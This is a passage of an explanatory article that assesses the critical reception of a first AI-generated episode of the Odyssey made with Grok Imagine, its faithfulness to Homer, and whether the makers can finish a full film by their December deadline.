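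The ships are a real improvement on the Calypso video, in which the oars didn't touch the water. Different people made the episode, and Grok Imagine had received its big update in between, so either change could explain the improvement.

Errors also matter less in landscapes, because nobody knows where each rock on an imaginary headland should be. People notice tiny errors in faces, and the faces drew most of the complaints about the pictures. A Chinese summary of Mashable's review, 环球网's *马斯克分享AI版《奥德赛》首集，AI视频常见问题集中显现* (2026), lists unnaturally perfect teeth, hair that looks almost like water, and oddly blurred skin. Background detail also appears abruptly, much as it does in a video game when the player approaches an object. Amprazis noticed vacant stares.

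Mashable attributed the look of the skin to the generator's poor handling of light and perspective. That may be right, but the compression that video generators rely on could also blur fine texture, as could enlarging a 720p picture. Teeth like these also appear in earlier Hollywood films set in ancient Greece.

The characters look alike, which is a more serious fault for a long film. Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s Odyssey is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, calls the faces "interchangeable", and TechCrunch's reviewer complained of one bearded man after another. This is probably partly because generators work by association. A user who asks for a bearded Greek warrior ten times is likely to get ten similar men, each close to the typical warrior in the training videos.

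Research on consistency doesn't necessarily help, because a system can keep Odysseus's face perfectly consistent and still give his companions nearly the same face. The makers could probably have avoided this resemblance by designing each man separately and giving Grok Imagine a reference image for each.

Confusing Odysseus with his second-in-command, Eurylochus, would matter more in later episodes, because viewers who can't tell them apart won't follow their quarrel. Eurylochus argues with Odysseus repeatedly and finally talks the starving crew into eating the sacred cattle of the Sun, which gets them all killed.

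### Speech and cuts

Reviewers also criticized the performances. Vargas calls them "robotic", and GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy* mentions "stilted line deliveries". TechCrunch's reviewer criticizes the dialogue, joking that it makes Nolan's sound like Shakespeare.

A better voice generator or a good actor could make a line sound natural, but neither would give Odysseus anything clever to say. Homer's Odysseus talks his way out of almost everything, so a scene in which he hits the furniture in anger is a poor start. A person either wrote that scene or accepted it from a chatbot.

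Quiroz-Gutierrez reports complaints about jarring transitions. One viewer thought the hard cuts made it easy to see where a new prompt began. But nearly every cut in an ordinary film is a hard cut, a change from one shot to the next with no fade or other effect, and Nolan's film must contain many that nobody notices.

A cut becomes obvious when the shots on either side don't match. The light may come from a different direction, the background sound may change, or a man who was walking may be standing still. On a film set, much of this matches automatically because the same actors stand in the same place under the same lamps. When each shot is generated in a separate run, somebody has to check all of it. Seven minutes made from 28 clips has at least 27 joins, and a 90-minute film at the same rate would have 359.

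### Why reviewers got bored

The most damaging complaint is that the episode doesn't hold together. Hawking found no coherent narrative, only "portentous shots" that hint at a story, and compared it to a video game introduction that players skip. GeekTyrant made nearly the same comparison, and the battle nearly put GamesRadar+'s reviewer to sleep. TechCrunch's reviewer stayed attentive through nearly three hours of Nolan's version, but was checking how much time was left in Grok's before it was half over.

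Sceptics had predicted this weakness from the June trailer. Episode 1 apparently strings together striking images as the trailer did, but for more than three times as long. Odysseus also does very little in the scenes the reviews describe. He objects to the war but goes when his wife tells him to.

An old Greek story from outside the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* has a much better scene. Odysseus pretends to be mad to avoid the war and ploughs his land wildly. Palamedes, another Greek, puts the baby Telemachus in front of the plough. Odysseus turns aside to save him, which proves that he is sane. None of these images would be especially hard to generate. The reviewers who describe the plot don't mention the scene, so the makers seem to have left it out.

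If the script made Episode 1 dull, the dullness is weak evidence against Grok Imagine. The generator only had to make the pictures, and most reviewers thought some of them were good. A poor script would also have ruined a film with real actors. The tool's limits may still have affected the writing, because a team that expects trouble with long conversations will prefer short shots and a narrator.

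### How much weight the reactions deserve

Dislike of Musk probably made some of the reviews harsher. TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan*, an opinion piece of 2 November, calls the episode a "spectacular failure" and says its "ugly origins" make it worse. Those origins are a good reason to criticise Musk but don't affect whether a scene drags. Hawking mocks Musk's admirers as well as the video.

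Yet politics can't explain most of the verdict. GeekTyrant called the episode "an impressive demonstration" and hoped the technology would let independent filmmakers create ambitious films without a studio's budget, but it still found the story weak. TechCrunch's reviewer and Vargas also praised the images and complained about the people in them. The fault is probably real, since reviewers with such different attitudes named it.

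The replies on X are much weaker evidence. Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026) took its headline from the ridicule, and GamesRadar+ found viewers who called the video "soulless" and "terrible". Others told the makers it was a step forward. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes one who saw plenty of room for improvement but wrote that "the good news is there will be growth".

People reply to a post like this mainly when they feel strongly about it, and many had been arguing over Nolan's casting since January. X's software ranks the replies, and journalists tend to quote the funny ones. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the replies were hostile. To learn what ordinary viewers think, someone would have to show the episode to a random group without mentioning Musk, ideally alongside a conventional short film of the same length.

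The optimistic viewer is probably right about AI video in general. Grok Imagine's prospects are less certain, because the company laid off most of the team two weeks later.

### Is it accurate?

The episode doesn't reach the start of the *Odyssey*, the poem Musk promised. Amprazis complains that it covers events from the *Iliad* instead, but most of these events aren't in the *Iliad* either. The *Iliad* covers a few weeks in the last year of the war, long after Odysseus left home.

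The *Odyssey* does look back on his departure in several places, so viewers can compare:

| In Episode 1 | In Homer |
|---|---|
| Odysseus doesn't want to go to war | Right. In Book 24, Agamemnon's ghost recalls how hard it was to persuade him |
| Telemachus is a baby | Right, according to Agamemnon in Book 11 |
| Penelope tells her husband to go | Homer mentions nothing of the kind |
| The Greeks want vengeance | Right for the *Iliad*, where old Nestor urges them to avenge Helen's suffering |
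| Telemachus learns to fight during the war | Homer doesn't describe it, but the boy would be about ten by the end |

Episode 1's worst mistake is having Penelope send Odysseus to Troy, which is out of character for Homer's Penelope. In Book 18 of the Odyssey, she recalls that when he left, he took her by the wrist and warned her that some of the Greeks wouldn't come back. He asked her to look after his parents and told her to marry again if he hadn't returned by the time their son grew a beard. She may be altering the story a little, since the suitors are listening and she wants presents from them. But elsewhere she hates the war so much that she calls Troy "Evil-Troy", a place she can't bear to name.

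TechCrunch's reviewer remarked that all the characters seemed to have a skin colour Musk would approve of. If that is right, the makers left out Eurybates, the dark-skinned herald. He was with Odysseus at Troy, so he belongs in an episode about the expedition.

Several viewers and TechCrunch asked why the characters speak English if the film is historically accurate. This objection is weak, because Nolan's characters speak English too and Musk didn't mention language in his July promise. A king of the thirteenth century BC would have spoken a form of Greek several hundred years older than Homer's, which almost nobody could follow without subtitles. Musk did invite the question, though, by agreeing to a film in Homeric Greek ten minutes before he promised this one. Criticism of modern-sounding lines is fairer, because a writer can choose English words that don't sound modern.

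It is hard to tell from the reviews whether the ships, armour and houses are historically accurate. TechCrunch's reviewer felt unable to judge the history, and the other reviews describe the objects too vaguely to compare them with museum pieces. No archaeologist seems to have reviewed the episode. The episode may be more accurate than the July video, since none of these reviewers reports anything as glaring as the orange earplugs.

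Musk also promised a film "true to the art of Homer", but the episode goes wrong on this from the first minute. Homer begins near the end and lets the past come out through the characters' memories. The Roman poet Horace praised him about two thousand years ago for not starting the Trojan War from the egg that Helen hatched from. Episode 1 starts later than that, but still before the war, and moves forwards in the ordinary way, with a narrator to fill in the rest.

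These seven minutes, all set before the poem's first line, would also take up nearly 8% of a 90-minute film.

### No second episode by early December

By 6 December, 44 days after the release, news outlets had reported no second episode. They had also reported no release date, total number of episodes or statement from Musk, SpaceXAI or Wonder Studios that the plan had changed. GeekTyrant noted in October that there was no confirmed schedule.

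This silence has at least two plausible explanations. The makers may be finishing the whole film for release in the last days of December, in which case Episode 1 was a preview. Or SpaceXAI may have lost interest after the reviews, as RedShark News had suspected Musk would. The layoffs make the second explanation somewhat more likely, because a company about to release a feature would have good reason to keep the people who understood the generator, at least until January. On the other hand, Musk loses nothing by staying silent before the deadline, and he has let other dates pass without comment.

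### The pace the deadline requires

Reaching 90 minutes would take another 83 minutes, or twelve more seven-minute episodes. On 23 October the makers had 69 days left, so they needed to release one about every six days. At that rate, seven of the twelve would have come out by 6 December.

None did, so the remaining work has to fit into 25 days. The table also shows a film just over the Academy's 40-minute minimum, which would need six episodes in all, and a film as long as Nolan's.

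| Length of the film | Episodes still needed | One every … from 23 October | One every … from 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 40 minutes | 5 | 14 days | 5 days |
| 90 minutes | 12 | 6 days | 2 days |
| 173 minutes | 24 | 3 days | 1 day |

The makers' actual pace was far slower than any of these. If seven minutes really took 94 days, 90 minutes would take

94 × 90 / 7 ≈ 1,209 days,

and the film would be ready in November 2029. The 40-minute version would arrive in January 2028.

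Those dates are much too pessimistic, because nobody outside the project knows when the work began. SpaceXAI may have spent August and September looking for a partner. The earlier estimate of 4,000 hours for a whole film implies about 310 hours for seven minutes, or two weeks' work for four people. The first episode also includes jobs that the makers needn't repeat in full, such as designing Odysseus and finding his voice.

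The makers can work on several episodes at once. On a conventional set, Matt Damon's scenes have to be shot one at a time, but separate teams can generate different scenes with Odysseus simultaneously, as long as they use the same reference images. If an episode takes one team ten days, each team could finish two in the remaining 25 days, so six teams could make all twelve.

By the same estimate of hours, twelve more episodes would take about 26 people working 40-hour weeks until 31 December. Five more would take about 11 people. Wonder Studios could probably find them, since Blackbird reports that it has built a worldwide network of AI filmmakers called RealDreams. X has also been willing to pay to attract people to the tool. After the July promise, it offered three prizes of up to $100,000 for prompts that showed what Grok Imagine could do, according to GamesRadar+.

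If six teams split the work, each will have its own idea of how Odysseus walks and talks, and someone must settle the script before any of them can begin. The transitions between episodes would need as much care as those between shots, which were already a weakness in an episode with a single director. Editing the film into one story has to wait until most of the parts exist, so the last week can't go entirely to generating new scenes.

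Even so, the deadline alone doesn't rule out the film. The 15 people who made *Hell Grind* reportedly produced 95 minutes in 14 days. At that pace, a team could start as late as 17 December and finish a full-length *Odyssey* by 31 December.
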